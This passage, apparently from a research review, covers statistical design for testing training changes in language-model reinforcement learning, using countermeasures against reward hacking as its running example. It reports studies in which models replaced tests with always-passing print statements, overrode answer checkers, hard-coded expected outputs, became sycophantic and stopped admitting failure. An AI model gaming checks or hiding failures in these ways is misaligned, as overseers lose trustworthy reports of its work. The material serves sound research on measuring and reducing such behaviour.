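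For all four parents in the table, the range was narrower when the branches started later. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found the same tendency in pre-training, where a model learns to predict text. As models shared a larger fraction of their training before branching, the disagreement between their predictions shrank along a power law. This was a drawback for their purpose, because disagreement between models helps to estimate uncertainty, but it is an advantage when comparing recipes.

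A late branch point can shrink the effect as well as the noise, so it may not reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the effect of a countermeasure builds up steadily, so that 150 steps of treatment produce half the effect of 300. Detecting half the effect takes four times as many runs, which would cancel even the optimistic 3.4-fold reduction from lower noise. The branches would still use less compute in total because each is half as long, but with only a 1.6-fold reduction they would not.

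Branching from one parent has a statistical advantage over paired seeds. If every branch has its own independent seed, an unpaired test of the effect from that parent is valid, because the shared history is the same constant in both arms. The history then adds no variance to the comparison, and the test avoids the larger t-multiplier of a paired test. If each pair has a separate parent, the analysis has to use within-pair differences, and the larger multiplier applies.

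### How repeatable a measured effect is

Truong tested how consistent a treatment's effect is when branches restart from the same checkpoint with different branch seeds. He trained a very small transformer to add two numbers modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing.

Truong trained 20 runs, two from each of ten seeds, with different strengths of weight decay. He took 114 checkpoints from these runs, all from before the run's test accuracy first reached 95%. He chose them by the size of the weights and the training loss, so the choice could not depend on how the checkpoints would respond to the treatment.

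Truong continued each checkpoint three times with a pulse that tripled the weight decay for 200 steps, and three times without it. The two branches in a pair used the same seed and batches, and each pair had a new seed. The outcome was the difference between the two branches in the base-10 logarithm of the test loss.

He then divided the variation in this outcome into two parts. One part, σ²_checkpoint, is real variation in the effect between checkpoints, and the other, σ²_continuation, is variation between repeats at the same checkpoint. Reproducibility is the first part's share of the total:

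σ²_checkpoint / (σ²_checkpoint + σ²_continuation).

After 500 steps, the variance was 0.133 between checkpoints and 0.009 between repeats, which gives a reproducibility of 0.93 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.97). In terms of the loss itself, a typical deviation was a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints and about 1.25 between repeats. A single pair of branches therefore measured the effect at one checkpoint fairly well, but the effect could be quite different at the next checkpoint.

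Reproducibility fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000. The effects differed more between checkpoints than before, but the noise between repeats grew much faster. Averaging about 10 pairs per checkpoint at 1,000 steps, or about 13 at 2,000, would reduce this noise enough to bring reproducibility back to 0.93.

The choice of outcome also mattered. At 500 steps, 61% of the checkpoints had test accuracy below 1% and 14% had test accuracy above 99%, so the difference in accuracy would have been close to zero for most pairs. A hacking rate could hide an effect in the same way if most branches are still near 0, or already near 1, when the team measures them.

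Reinforcement learning may lose reproducibility sooner than this experiment did. Truong's paired branches saw identical batches to the end, which reinforcement learning cannot guarantee.

### Short branches in everyday research

Developers already use short branches to find out which parts of a new method matter. *FORKGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a reinforcement learning method for diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked text. The "fork" refers to branching within a response. The model returns to an uncertain point in its answer and tries several continuations, and the method uses the results to judge each part of the answer separately.

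To test the components, Jia and colleagues started from a public checkpoint of an earlier method, JustGRPO, and reloaded it for every run. Each variant had ten further updates with each of five seeds. These are the average scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with standard deviations across the five runs:

| Variant | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| JustGRPO, continued | 88.81 ± 0.53 |
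| Forks, comparing continuations from the same point | 89.69 ± 0.21 |
| Forks, scoring each segment of the answer | 89.45 ± 0.29 |
| Full method | 90.31 ± 0.06 |

The four variants took 200 updates in total. Training each one five times from the beginning for 100 updates, as in the method's main runs, would have taken 2,000. The 1.5-point difference between the first and last rows is about six times its standard error, so seed noise is unlikely to explain it. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, because the continued JustGRPO runs sampled 16 responses per problem and the others sampled 32. A variant that sampled 32 responses without any forks scored 89.14%.

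The way the branches resumed could also have affected the scores. Public checkpoints often contain only weights, without the optimizer state. If this one did, Adam was still rebuilding its moving averages during all ten updates, which would have favored a method less sensitive to that disruption.

In full training from the original model, the method scored 90.4%, 0.8 points higher than JustGRPO's 89.6%. Each method was run only once, so this comparison cannot show whether the larger gain in the short branches would last through a full run.

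## How far a result from one checkpoint carries

A gain over ten updates from a saved checkpoint may shrink, grow or vanish when a team trains with the change from the beginning. In a full run, the change acts for longer and on a model that has never trained without it. A branched comparison can therefore accurately measure the effect of a change from one checkpoint but poorly predict its effect in a full run.

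### What a branched comparison estimates

Suppose the branch point divides a run into an early part and a late part, and each part can use either the control recipe (C) or the treatment recipe (T). Let Y(CT) be the expected outcome of a run that uses control before the branch point and treatment after it, and define Y(CC), Y(TC) and Y(TT) in the same way.

The effect of using the treatment from the beginning is Y(TT) − Y(CC). Branches from a control parent estimate Y(CT) − Y(CC), the effect of starting the treatment at this state and continuing it over this horizon. The difference between the two effects is whatever early treatment adds to a run that also has late treatment:

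Y(TT) − Y(CC) = [Y(CT) − Y(CC)] + [Y(TT) − Y(CT)].

Branches from a control parent can't measure the effect of early treatment, because none of them received it. That effect can be positive or negative. If a countermeasure can prevent a habit but not remove one, almost all of its benefit comes from early treatment, and branches that start after the habit has formed will show no benefit. If a penalty mainly slows early learning, branches that start late will miss most of the slowdown.

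A team can also branch from a parent that already had the treatment. Those branches estimate Y(TT) − Y(TC), the effect of keeping the treatment on instead of switching it off. This can differ from the effect of switching it on late, even over the same horizon. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis point out that training updates need not commute, so applying A and then B can lead to a different model than applying B and then A.

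### Parents, branches and the standard error

The effect may also differ between parent checkpoints trained with the same recipe. The true effect at one parent is the difference between the arms that we would measure with infinitely many branches. Let σ_d be the standard deviation of this true effect across parents, and let σ_b be the standard deviation of the outcome across branches of one arm from one parent.

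Suppose a team trains J independent parents and runs B branches per arm from each. At any one parent, each arm's average has variance σ_b²/B, so the measured difference has noise variance 2σ_b²/B. The true effect at that parent adds σ_d². Averaging over the parents gives

Var = σ_d²/J + 2σ_b²/(JB).

Extra branches reduce only the σ_b term, while extra parents reduce both. (The formula assumes a separate seed for every branch. If the arms share seeds and their outcomes have correlation ρ at a given parent, the σ_b term shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ.)

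Parents cost compute, though, so the best design depends on prices. Let c_p be the cost of training one parent to the branch point and c_b the cost of one branch. The whole experiment costs J(c_p + 2Bc_b). Multiplying this by the variance removes J and leaves

σ_d²c_p + 4σ_b²c_b + 2Bσ_d²c_b + 2σ_b²c_p/B.

Only two of these terms depend on B. One rises with B and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

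B* = (σ_b/σ_d)√(c_p/c_b).

Running several branches per parent is worthwhile when branches are noisy, the effect is similar at every parent, or parents take a lot of compute to train. If the team already has suitable checkpoints, c_p is zero and the best plan is to run one branch per arm from as many parents as possible.

This example uses σ_b = 0.10, the median standard deviation in the eight continuation tests by Feng and colleagues, and an assumed σ_d of 0.05. If the branch point is step 150 of 300, a branch takes as many steps as a parent, and B* is 2. Five parents with two branches per arm take 3,750 steps, and the standard error is √(0.0005 + 0.002) = 0.05. The same number of steps would cover 12.5 full runs, or 6.25 per arm, and with the full-run standard deviation of 0.185 the standard error would be about 0.105.

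Branching estimates the effect of 150 steps of treatment, while the other design estimates the effect of 300. If 150 steps have only half the effect of 300, branching's apparent twofold advantage in precision almost disappears. Using the median for σ_b also favours branching. With 0.146, the typical value after allowing for the most variable checkpoints, its standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.069.

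The value of σ_d matters most when there are few parents. This table shows the standard error of the average effect for three values of σ_d, with σ_b fixed at 0.10.

| Design | Steps | σ_d = 0 | σ_d = 0.05 | σ_d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 parents, 1 branch per arm | 3,600 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.061 |
| 5 parents, 2 branches per arm | 3,750 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| 1 parent, 10 branches per arm | 3,150 | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.110 |

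An assumed σ_d of 0.05 may be too low. In Truong's experiment with a small transformer, the variances after 500 steps imply that σ_d was more than five times σ_b. At that ratio, a second pair of branches per parent would be worth running only if a parent took about 60 times as much compute as a branch. Truong deliberately drew checkpoints from different stages of training and from runs with different settings, so parents saved at the same step of one recipe should vary less.

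Degrees of freedom are another reason to favour parents over branches. The analysis has to treat each parent as one observation, so a t-test with five parents has four degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.776, which gives an interval of roughly ±0.14 in the example. Eight parents with one branch per arm have a slightly larger standard error, but their multiplier is 2.365 and their interval is about ±0.125. The formula for B* ignores the multiplier, so in small experiments it gives slightly too many branches per parent.

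### Counting branches as if they were runs

Ten branches per arm from a single parent resemble an ordinary experiment with ten runs per arm. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.10²/10), or 0.045, which is correct for the effect at that parent. For the average effect across parents, the true standard error is 0.067, because the effect varies between parents with standard deviation σ_d and the team has sampled only one parent. The 20 results can't be used to estimate this variation, since they all started from the same state. Even with unlimited branches from that parent, the standard error for the average effect could not fall below 0.05.

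Statisticians use the term *pseudoreplication* for the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units. Patterson and colleagues compare a learning algorithm to a subspecies of lab rat and each trained agent to a single animal. Sending one rat through a maze ten times gives a good estimate of that rat's performance but little information about the subspecies.

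Suppose the average effect across parents in the example is zero. A t-test on the 20 branches at the 5% level would still be significant about 18% of the time. Many of these results would be correct for the parent tested, which does respond to the treatment, but the team would be wrong to present them as facts about the recipe.

To avoid the problem, the team can calculate one difference per parent, averaged over its branches, and use those J differences as the data. The parents must also come from separate runs. Checkpoints from steps 150 and 240 of one run share 150 steps of history, so they are not independent.

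The same issue arises with the pre-trained model. Most research on BERT used the single checkpoint that its developers released. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 new versions that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. On most tests, the original's score fell within the range of the new ones. But it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them on a reading test. Small differences in the training setup may account for some of this.

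For studies that apply a change to an existing checkpoint, Sellam and colleagues recommend applying it to many checkpoints and comparing each with its unchanged version. They compute their confidence interval with a bootstrap that resamples both the pre-training seeds and the test examples, to account for chance variation in both. The obstacle is compute, since each of their models took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

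By this standard, even full reinforcement learning runs are branches. Feng and colleagues' 20 main runs all started from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so their spread reflects what reinforcement learning does to that model. The researchers also fine-tuned a second starting model, trained 20 more runs from it, and again found that disclosure varied much more than the solve rate. In small tests with three runs each, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4 did not show the same large variation in disclosure.

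### One penalty, tested in full runs and in branches

Feng and colleagues' anchor, the penalty for moving away from the starting model on failed responses, is one of the few treatments that researchers have tested both ways. It was mainly meant to make disclosure more consistent, so the natural measure of its effect is the standard deviation of the disclosure rate with the anchor divided by the standard deviation without it. A ratio below 1 means the anchor reduced the variation.

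| Experiment | Treatment arm | Control arm | SD ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full runs, 20 pairs | Anchor on throughout | Anchor never on | 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.80 |
| Branches from 10 anchored parents | Anchor stays on | Anchor switched off | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.78 |
| Branches from 8 unanchored parents | Anchor switched on | Anchor stays off | 0.60 | 0.33 to 1.09 |

With the anchor on, the standard deviation of disclosure fell from 0.189 to 0.089 in the full runs and from 0.138 to 0.065 in the branches from anchored parents. Branches varied less with the anchor on for eight of the ten parents. Both reductions are about 53%, but they describe different kinds of variation. Full runs differ because of everything that happened since step 0. Each branch was compared only with others from the same parent, so the spread among branches comes from token sampling after step 150.

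The interval for unanchored parents includes 1, so the experiment did not establish that switching the anchor on partway reduces variation. Feng and colleagues may be right that the effect depends on the training history, but the difference between 0.47 and 0.60 is too small to show this, given the uncertainty in either number. The anchor could work equally well after both histories, or it could do nothing after an unanchored one. If the true ratio for unanchored parents were 0.60, the experiment would have needed about 22 parents, instead of the eight it had, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

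This gap matters because a team that branches from ordinary checkpoints is in the same situation as the inconclusive experiment. The clearer branching result is about whether to keep an anchor that the run has had since the start.

The measured loss in solve rate from the anchor also did not grow in proportion to the number of steps. The anchor lowered the solve rate by 0.043 when kept on for the last 150 steps and by 0.060 when used for all 300. Doubling the branch result predicts a loss of 0.086, just inside the upper end of the full-run interval (0.031 to 0.089).

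Some of the anchor's effects carried over to other tasks and models better than others did:

| Setting (full runs) | SD ratio for disclosure | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.47 | −0.060 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 0.30 | −0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 0.32 | +0.069 |

Disclosure became more consistent in all three settings. The loss in solve rate did not carry over to the larger model, which solved more puzzles with the anchor. The effect on average disclosure was small and uncertain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, where the average went from 0.63 to 0.68, but for the 7-billion-parameter model the average rose from 0.32 to 0.80.

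### How training history changes what a model can learn

The best-known comparison between changing a run partway and starting again comes from OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself and beat the world champions in April 2019. During its ten months of training, its developers changed the network, the training process or the version of the game more than 20 times without starting over. Each time, they used a procedure they called *surgery* to convert the existing model into one that fitted the new setup and played about equally well, then continued training.

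Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch using only OpenAI Five's final setup. Training took two months and about 20% of the compute used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, which had levelled off at a lower skill level. Rerun was still improving when the developers stopped training it.

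An agent trained through a long series of mid-run changes, each of which kept its skill intact, ended up weaker than one trained with the same changes in place from the start. The experiment does not show why, because there was only one run of each kind, and the original had also trained on older versions of the game and tried settings that its developers later dropped. Berner and colleagues left to future work the problem of continuing a long run without harming its final performance.

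Image classifiers show a similar effect under tighter control. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) compared two networks. One trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it, which is known as a *warm start*, and the other trained on all the data from fresh random weights. The warm-started network did worse on new examples. Warm-starting did not significantly harm logistic regression, a much simpler model with a single best solution.

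The remedies for this problem do not transfer reliably from one network to another either. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the experiment with several models. Penalties that keep the weights small more than closed the gap in most small networks but gave no advantage in the larger VGG-16. Partly resetting the weights worked well in VGG-16 but gave only marginal improvements in the smaller networks.

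A network's *plasticity* is its ability to keep learning, and large language models can lose it too. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds this loss in models with more than 100 million parameters, including some trained on the same kind of data throughout. Larger models still lose plasticity, but later, often after many more tokens.

*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) provides more direct evidence for reinforcement learning. It studies models that had too much supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning began. These models had large gradients, but their weights barely moved in a useful direction and their scores hardly improved. Merging the model with its original version, or resetting the neurons most responsible for the abnormal outputs, restored some of its ability to learn.

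If a parent checkpoint is in this condition, both arms of a branched comparison will change little, so a good treatment can look useless. If the control arm does not improve between the branch point and the end of the run, a small difference between the arms may reflect the parent more than the treatment.

A treatment can also work only during part of training. According to *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019), weight decay and data augmentation affect early learning but matter little near convergence. Branches from a late checkpoint would suggest that neither is worth using, although both can help when used from the start.

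But starting early is not always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on 600 billion tokens. They added the same safety material, such as rewritten versions of harmful texts and examples of refusals, from the beginning, after 20% of training, or after 60%. Until they added it, the model saw only safe text.

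The best time to introduce the material depended on how the researchers generated responses. With ordinary sampling, the models that got it after 20% or 60% of training were the least likely to continue a harmful prompt, even though they had trained on less of it. With a search method that drops continuations likely to lead to a warning marker for harmful text, the model that had the material from the beginning was the safest.

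The error bars make the evidence for any particular starting time look stronger than it is. They come from five seeds, but the search method gave deterministic results, so the seeds seem to have varied only the sampling of responses. Each starting time had one trained model, so some of the differences between starting times could be due to luck in training.

### Effects that fade or reverse

A short branch can favour the wrong recipe even from the right starting point. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared training methods on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that some methods looked better with little compute but were worse with more. For example, small batches led early on, but larger batches overtook them. Allowing longer responses slowed early progress but raised the final score.

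They describe each method's progress with an S-shaped curve. With C for the computing used so far, it can be written as

gain = G / (1 + (H/C)^q),

where G is the gain the method would reach with unlimited computing, H is the computing it needs to reach half of that gain, and q sets how steep the curve is. A method with a small H reaches half of its own gain early, and a method with a large G finishes high. Suppose two methods have the same q, and one has both the smaller H and the smaller G. It leads at first and falls behind later only if its H is smaller by a large enough factor: the ratio of the larger H to the smaller, raised to the power q, has to exceed the ratio of the larger G to the smaller.

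Suppose q = 1, the fast method has G = 0.25 and H = 1,000 processor-hours, and the slow method has G = 0.31 and H = 2,000. After 1,000 hours, the fast method has gained 0.125 and the slow one 0.103. The curves cross at about 3,200 hours, and by 16,000 hours the slow method has gained 0.276 and the fast one 0.235. Repeating the 1,000-hour runs would not reveal this, because the fast method really is ahead at that point.

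Measuring the branches at several horizons can help, because a shrinking gap is a warning that the difference may not last. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first 8,000 processor-hours of a run and compared the predictions with the next 8,000. For stable recipes, the predictions closely matched the results. They left out roughly the first 1,500 hours because including them made the fits less reliable, which suggests that very short experiments are the hardest to extrapolate from.

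This method worked for the pass rate on mathematics problems, which the reward pushes steadily upwards. It is less promising for behaviour that the reward does not constrain, such as disclosure, where a run's rank halfway through barely predicted its final rank.

The effect of a change can also depend on the rest of the recipe. In Khatri and colleagues' early experiments, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, much more than their margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs. After they improved several other parts of the recipe, removing this fix made little difference to a model of the same size, but the fix still helped a larger model of a different design.

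Whether it helps to reuse a smaller trained model as the starting point for a larger one also depends on the length of training. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) finds that reusing the smaller model tends to beat training from scratch when the budget is at most about 20 tokens per parameter. With longer training, starting from scratch is increasingly the better choice.

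A treatment that only slows learning will look as if it suppresses behaviours that develop late, because at any fixed step the treated model is at an earlier stage of training than the control. Feng and colleagues checked their anchor for this. At step 150, the unanchored runs had a standard deviation of disclosure of 0.139 and about the same average solve rate as the anchored runs at step 300. Slower learning could therefore account for about half of the fall in standard deviation from 0.189 to 0.089. A team can make the same check by comparing the arms at equal solve rates as well as at equal steps.

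Results from full runs also depend on when training stops. Feng and colleagues trained a few of their models beyond step 300. At step 300, three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model disclosed failure at very different rates, with a standard deviation of 0.273. By step 600 the rates had converged to 0.039, 0 and 0, so the model almost never admitted failure in any run. Five runs of the 7-billion-parameter model still ranged from 0 to 0.918 at step 600. In another model, an apparent collapse in disclosure was mostly a change of wording. At step 1,200, a detector for specific phrases found disclosure in 6.7% of failures, while broader detectors found it in about 90%.

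Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest matching an intervention's length to the lifetime of the state it disturbs. For optimizer memory, that is one or two half-lives, and for the start of a new phase, such as fine-tuning, they suggest one to five passes through the data. These lengths suit experiments on how earlier training affects later training. A team choosing a training recipe also needs to know whether the effect lasts until the end of training.

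### When the narrow answer is the right one

Often the decision is about a run already under way. A team may have spent weeks training a model whose scores have stopped rising, and want to know whether to change the learning rate or switch on a penalty for the remaining steps. The team then needs to estimate the effect of making the change at the current checkpoint and training to the planned end. Separate runs with the change from the beginning would take longer and would instead estimate the effect of using it throughout training.

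The statistics are also simpler because the team wants the effect at only one parent. Differences between parents don't matter, so the standard error of 0.045 from ten branches per arm is correct. The branches count as ordinary replicates for a decision about this run, although treating them that way would be pseudoreplication if the claim were about the recipe.

Developers regularly change training partway through a run. In its study of a training plateau, *AutoRL* resumed saved checkpoints from steps 100 and 135, with changes that took effect at the next step. Its agents can adjust the penalty for moving away from a reference model, the way the algorithm scores responses, and the grader without restarting the run. OpenAI Five had to switch to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its match against the world champions, too late to retrain from scratch. Berner and colleagues estimate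 that starting again after each major change would have lengthened the project from ten months to 40.

Some effects appear only in a model that has already learned a great deal. Berner and colleagues tested how far ahead an agent should weigh its rewards. They expected only a skilled agent to plan far ahead, so they resumed training from a strong one several times with different time horizons, keeping the original three minutes as a control. Win rates rose as they extended the horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes, with diminishing returns. Agents trained from scratch for the same time might have shown no benefit.

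For such a decision, the branches should run as long as the real training will. If 150 steps remain, the team can't tell from ten-step branches whether an early gain will last. Shorter branches save compute, but the team then has to assume something about the rest of the curve.

The team can reasonably keep the best branch as its final model, but it should judge the change only by the difference between the arms' averages. With a standard deviation of 0.10 between branches, the best of ten will on average be about 0.15 above the average of its arm. This advantage is real for that one model, but it comes from chance rather than from the change.

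## Comparisons inside a single training run

Paired seeds and checkpoint branching both train the two arms separately. A within-run comparison puts both arms in one run and separates them by time or by prompt. For example, a team testing a penalty for reward hacking could switch the penalty on and off every 20 steps, or apply it to half of the prompts throughout the run.

In an ordinary ablation, by contrast, developers remove one component and train a separate model without it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that reduced the number of words associated with self-reflection. Near the end of training, mathematics responses averaged 0.6 of these words with the penalty and 7.3 in a separate run without it. Separate runs also differ by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap.

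### Switching the treatment on and off

The simplest version is a before-and-after comparison. The team trains without the penalty for a while, switches it on, and compares the hacking rates. The difference includes any drift that would have happened anyway. Suppose the hacking rate would rise from 20% to 40% without the penalty, and the penalty lowers that final rate by 15 points. The team sees the rate rise from 20% to 25% and concludes that the penalty increased hacking.

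A reversal adds a third period with the penalty off again and compares the middle period with the average of the other two. If hacking would have risen from 20% to 40% to 60% without the penalty, the outer periods average 40%. The middle period, with the penalty on, shows 25%, so the estimate is 15 points, which is correct if the penalty has no lasting effect. This method cancels steady drift but not drift that changes direction.

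The rate of hacking can fall and rise during training without any treatment. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems where they could rewrite the tests. At first the models often tried to, but their rewrites earned no reward, so they went back to solving the problems. Later they began to replace the tests with print statements that always pass, and successful hacking became their main behavior. If a team had switched on a useless penalty only during the middle phase, hacking would have fallen and then returned, which is the same pattern a working penalty would produce in a reversal.

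Published reinforcement learning experiments on language models rarely, if ever, switch a countermeasure on or off at random or assign it to random prompts. The closest example is Dynalize, a method that adds and removes penalties during a run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model as a counsellor, with a reward model that predicts which replies psychologists prefer. Every five steps, another language model read 32 recent responses and could add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. The software removed a penalty once no sampled response triggered it.

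The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew until a penalty for it took effect. This alone is weak evidence that the penalty worked, because the growth might have stopped anyway. The timing of the penalties also biases the comparison, because each one starts just after a habit has shown up in a small sample. Some habits will have been unusually common at that moment by chance and would have become rarer without a penalty.

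A separate run without penalties provides better evidence. In that run, the share of "Okay" replies kept growing to about 60%, and at the end replies showed more than four of the penalised habits on average, compared with fewer than two with Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues therefore base their main conclusion on a comparison between runs, even though they recorded when each penalty started and stopped.

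### Choosing the blocks at random

Technology companies often run *switchback experiments*, which switch between treatments at random over time. If a ride-hailing company tries a new pricing rule on half of its drivers, it also affects the other half, because they compete for the same passengers. The company can instead apply one rule to the whole city at a time, flipping a coin for each block of hours to choose between the old rule and the new one. Drift then favours neither rule on average, though it still adds noise.

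Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, worked out how often to flip the coin when effects linger. They call this lingering *carryover*. If carryover lasts m periods, the outcome in a period depends on the treatment in that period and in the m periods before it, but on nothing earlier. To estimate the effect of a permanent switch, they use only periods for which this whole window of m + 1 periods had the same treatment. With Y_t for the outcome in period t and T for the number of periods, the estimate is

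1/(T − m) × Σ Y_t (I₁/p₁ − I₀/p₀),

where the sum runs from period m + 1 to period T. I₁ is 1 if the whole window had the treatment and 0 otherwise, and p₁ is the probability of that happening. I₀ and p₀ are the same for the control.

More frequent coin flips give more independent blocks but fewer windows with a single treatment. Under Bojinov and colleagues' assumptions, the best compromise is to flip a fair coin once every m periods, where m is the carryover length, with the first and last blocks twice as long. In a 300-step run with a carryover of 20 steps, 13 flips give a 40-step block at each end and eleven 20-step blocks between them. A window in the middle of the run always spans two blocks, so it has a one-in-four chance of being all treatment, and the estimate gives each step with an all-treatment window a weight of four.

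Thirteen blocks are too few for this estimate to be useful. Even if the penalty did nothing and the hacking rate were exactly 30% throughout, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points according to the paper's variance formula, because the number of usable windows in each arm is random. Dividing each arm's sum by the total weight it actually received removes this error but not the noise from drift, and it introduces a slight bias in short experiments.

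The analysis also depends on knowing how long carryover lasts. In one simulation, each treated period raised the outcome by 1 in that period and in each of the next two, for a total effect of 3. When the analysis assumed that carryover lasted one period instead of two, the average estimate was 2. Assuming three periods kept the estimate unbiased but increased its variance by 50%.

Experimenters can test an assumed carryover length by running two switchback experiments designed for different lengths and comparing the estimates. Bojinov and colleagues recommend making such experiments more than 100 carryover lengths long. If carryover lasts 20 steps, finding the right block length takes over 2,000 training steps.

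### Carryover through the weights

A training penalty changes the model's weights, and the change lasts until later updates undo it. By comparison, surge pricing typically affects a ride-hailing platform for an hour or two. Adam's running averages also add some carryover, but it fades with a known half-life, while the change in the weights has no comparable half-life.

This biases all three ways of switching over time. In a before-and-after comparison, the first steps with the penalty still reflect habits the model learned without it. In a reversal, the final control period starts from a model the penalty has changed. Random switching has both problems at every change of treatment, and Bojinov and colleagues warn that their estimate becomes too noisy to use when carryover lasts about as long as the experiment.

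The bias can be large. Suppose the log-odds of hacking (the logarithm of the hacking rate divided by one minus the rate) rise by 0.05 per step without the penalty and fall by 0.05 per step with it. The run starts at a hacking rate of 50% and alternates between 20-step blocks, beginning without the penalty. The rate climbs from 50% to 73% in each block without the penalty and returns to 50% in each block with it. Both kinds of block have the same average hacking rate, so the penalty seems to do nothing. Yet after 300 consecutive steps, the rate would be close to 100% without the penalty and close to zero with it.

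Random blocks would do somewhat better. While the rate is near 50%, treatment and control blocks would differ by about 24 points on average, but that difference reflects the effect of only 20 steps of treatment.

In this example, the team could detect the effect by comparing how much hacking changes during each block, rather than its average level. But the change can depend on how much hacking is left. If the penalty eliminates hacking, there are no hacks to reward after the team switches the penalty off, so the rate stays at zero until the model finds the hack again. Until then, treatment and control blocks look the same even though the penalty worked.

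When a model trains on one task after another, carryover can be large and uneven. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained a model on mathematics for two passes through the data and then on chat for two more. Its chat score was 9.6 points lower than that of a model trained only on chat. In the opposite order, the mathematics score was 1.3 points lower than that of a model trained only on mathematics.

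Going back to an earlier treatment does not necessarily return the model to its earlier state. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time and then returned to the first problem. Success on that problem rose, but the extra training suppressed abilities the model had already acquired.

A team can avoid carryover by restoring the same checkpoint before each block, but the experiment is then a branched comparison, like Truong's test of a weight-decay pulse.

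Switching a treatment on and off within a run is better suited to effects that start and stop with the treatment. For example, adding a sentence that forbids hacking to the prompt can change the responses in the same step. A team could add the sentence at random steps and measure this immediate effect fairly well, but it would not learn how hundreds of steps of training with the sentence would change the model.

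### Assigning prompts to treatment and control

Dividing the run by prompt largely avoids the problem of drift, because every step can include both groups. The procedure is:

1. Before training, assign each prompt at random to treatment or control, and keep that assignment.
2. Train on both groups together, with the same mix at every step.
3. Apply the penalty only to responses to treatment prompts.
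4. Use the same hack detector on both groups and compare their hacking rates.

The assignment should be by prompt rather than by response. GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt, so penalising a random half of the responses to every prompt amounts to a noisy, half-strength penalty on all responses.

A team can also combine the two ways of dividing a run. The designs in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) randomize each item separately over time. In training, each prompt could likewise switch between treatment and control separately, which would give far more random assignments than switching the whole run.

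Both groups update the same weights, however many coin flips there are, so a penalty on one prompt can change the model's responses to another. Statisticians call this *interference*. Suppose the hacking rate is 60% without any penalty, and penalising a share s of the prompts lowers it by 40s percentage points on every prompt. Suppose also that the rate falls a further 10 points on the penalised prompts, because part of what the model learns is specific to them.

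| Share of prompts penalised | Hacking on control prompts | Hacking on penalised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – |
| Half | 40% | 30% |
| All | – | 10% |

Penalising every prompt reduces hacking by 50 points, but the within-run comparison gives a difference of 10. Adding prompts only makes the estimate of that difference more precise, and changing the share of prompts that are penalised doesn't affect the difference either. To detect the other 40 points, the team needs a second run with a different share, so it again has to compare separate runs.

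Spillover of this size is plausible for reward hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tests a countermeasure against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), overlong answers and cheating on code. Training that targeted only overlong answers reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. This was more than 90% of the reduction from targeting all three, which lowered sycophancy to 39.2%.

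If sycophancy prompts had been the control group for a countermeasure against overlong answers, they might have received most of the benefit too. The spillover could be smaller within a single run, because the reward would keep encouraging sycophancy on the control prompts. The spillover also depends on the kind of hacking, since detecting cheating on code required its own training data.

Hacking spreads between tasks. In the environment of *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could override the program that checks their answers. After reinforcement learning there, Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on a separate programming test rose from 3% to 17%. On that test, models cheated differently, by writing the expected test answers directly into their code. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to hack with one introduction at the start of its prompts. It hacked in 49.8% of cases with that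 introduction and 53.6% with another that explicitly forbade hacking. A penalty on changes to the model's behaviour reduced hacking to almost zero with all four introductions tested.

Interference may also change during a run, so low interference in the first few steps doesn't guarantee low interference later. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) measured how much an update on one batch of problems affects a model's answers to others, and found that the effect grew as training went on.

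The bias can also go the other way. If the model learns to tell the groups apart and hacks more where there is no penalty, the control rate rises and the difference between the groups overstates the penalty's benefit. This is less likely with randomly assigned prompts of the same kind than with whole environments, which are easy to distinguish. But whole environments may have less in common, so the spillover between them could be smaller.

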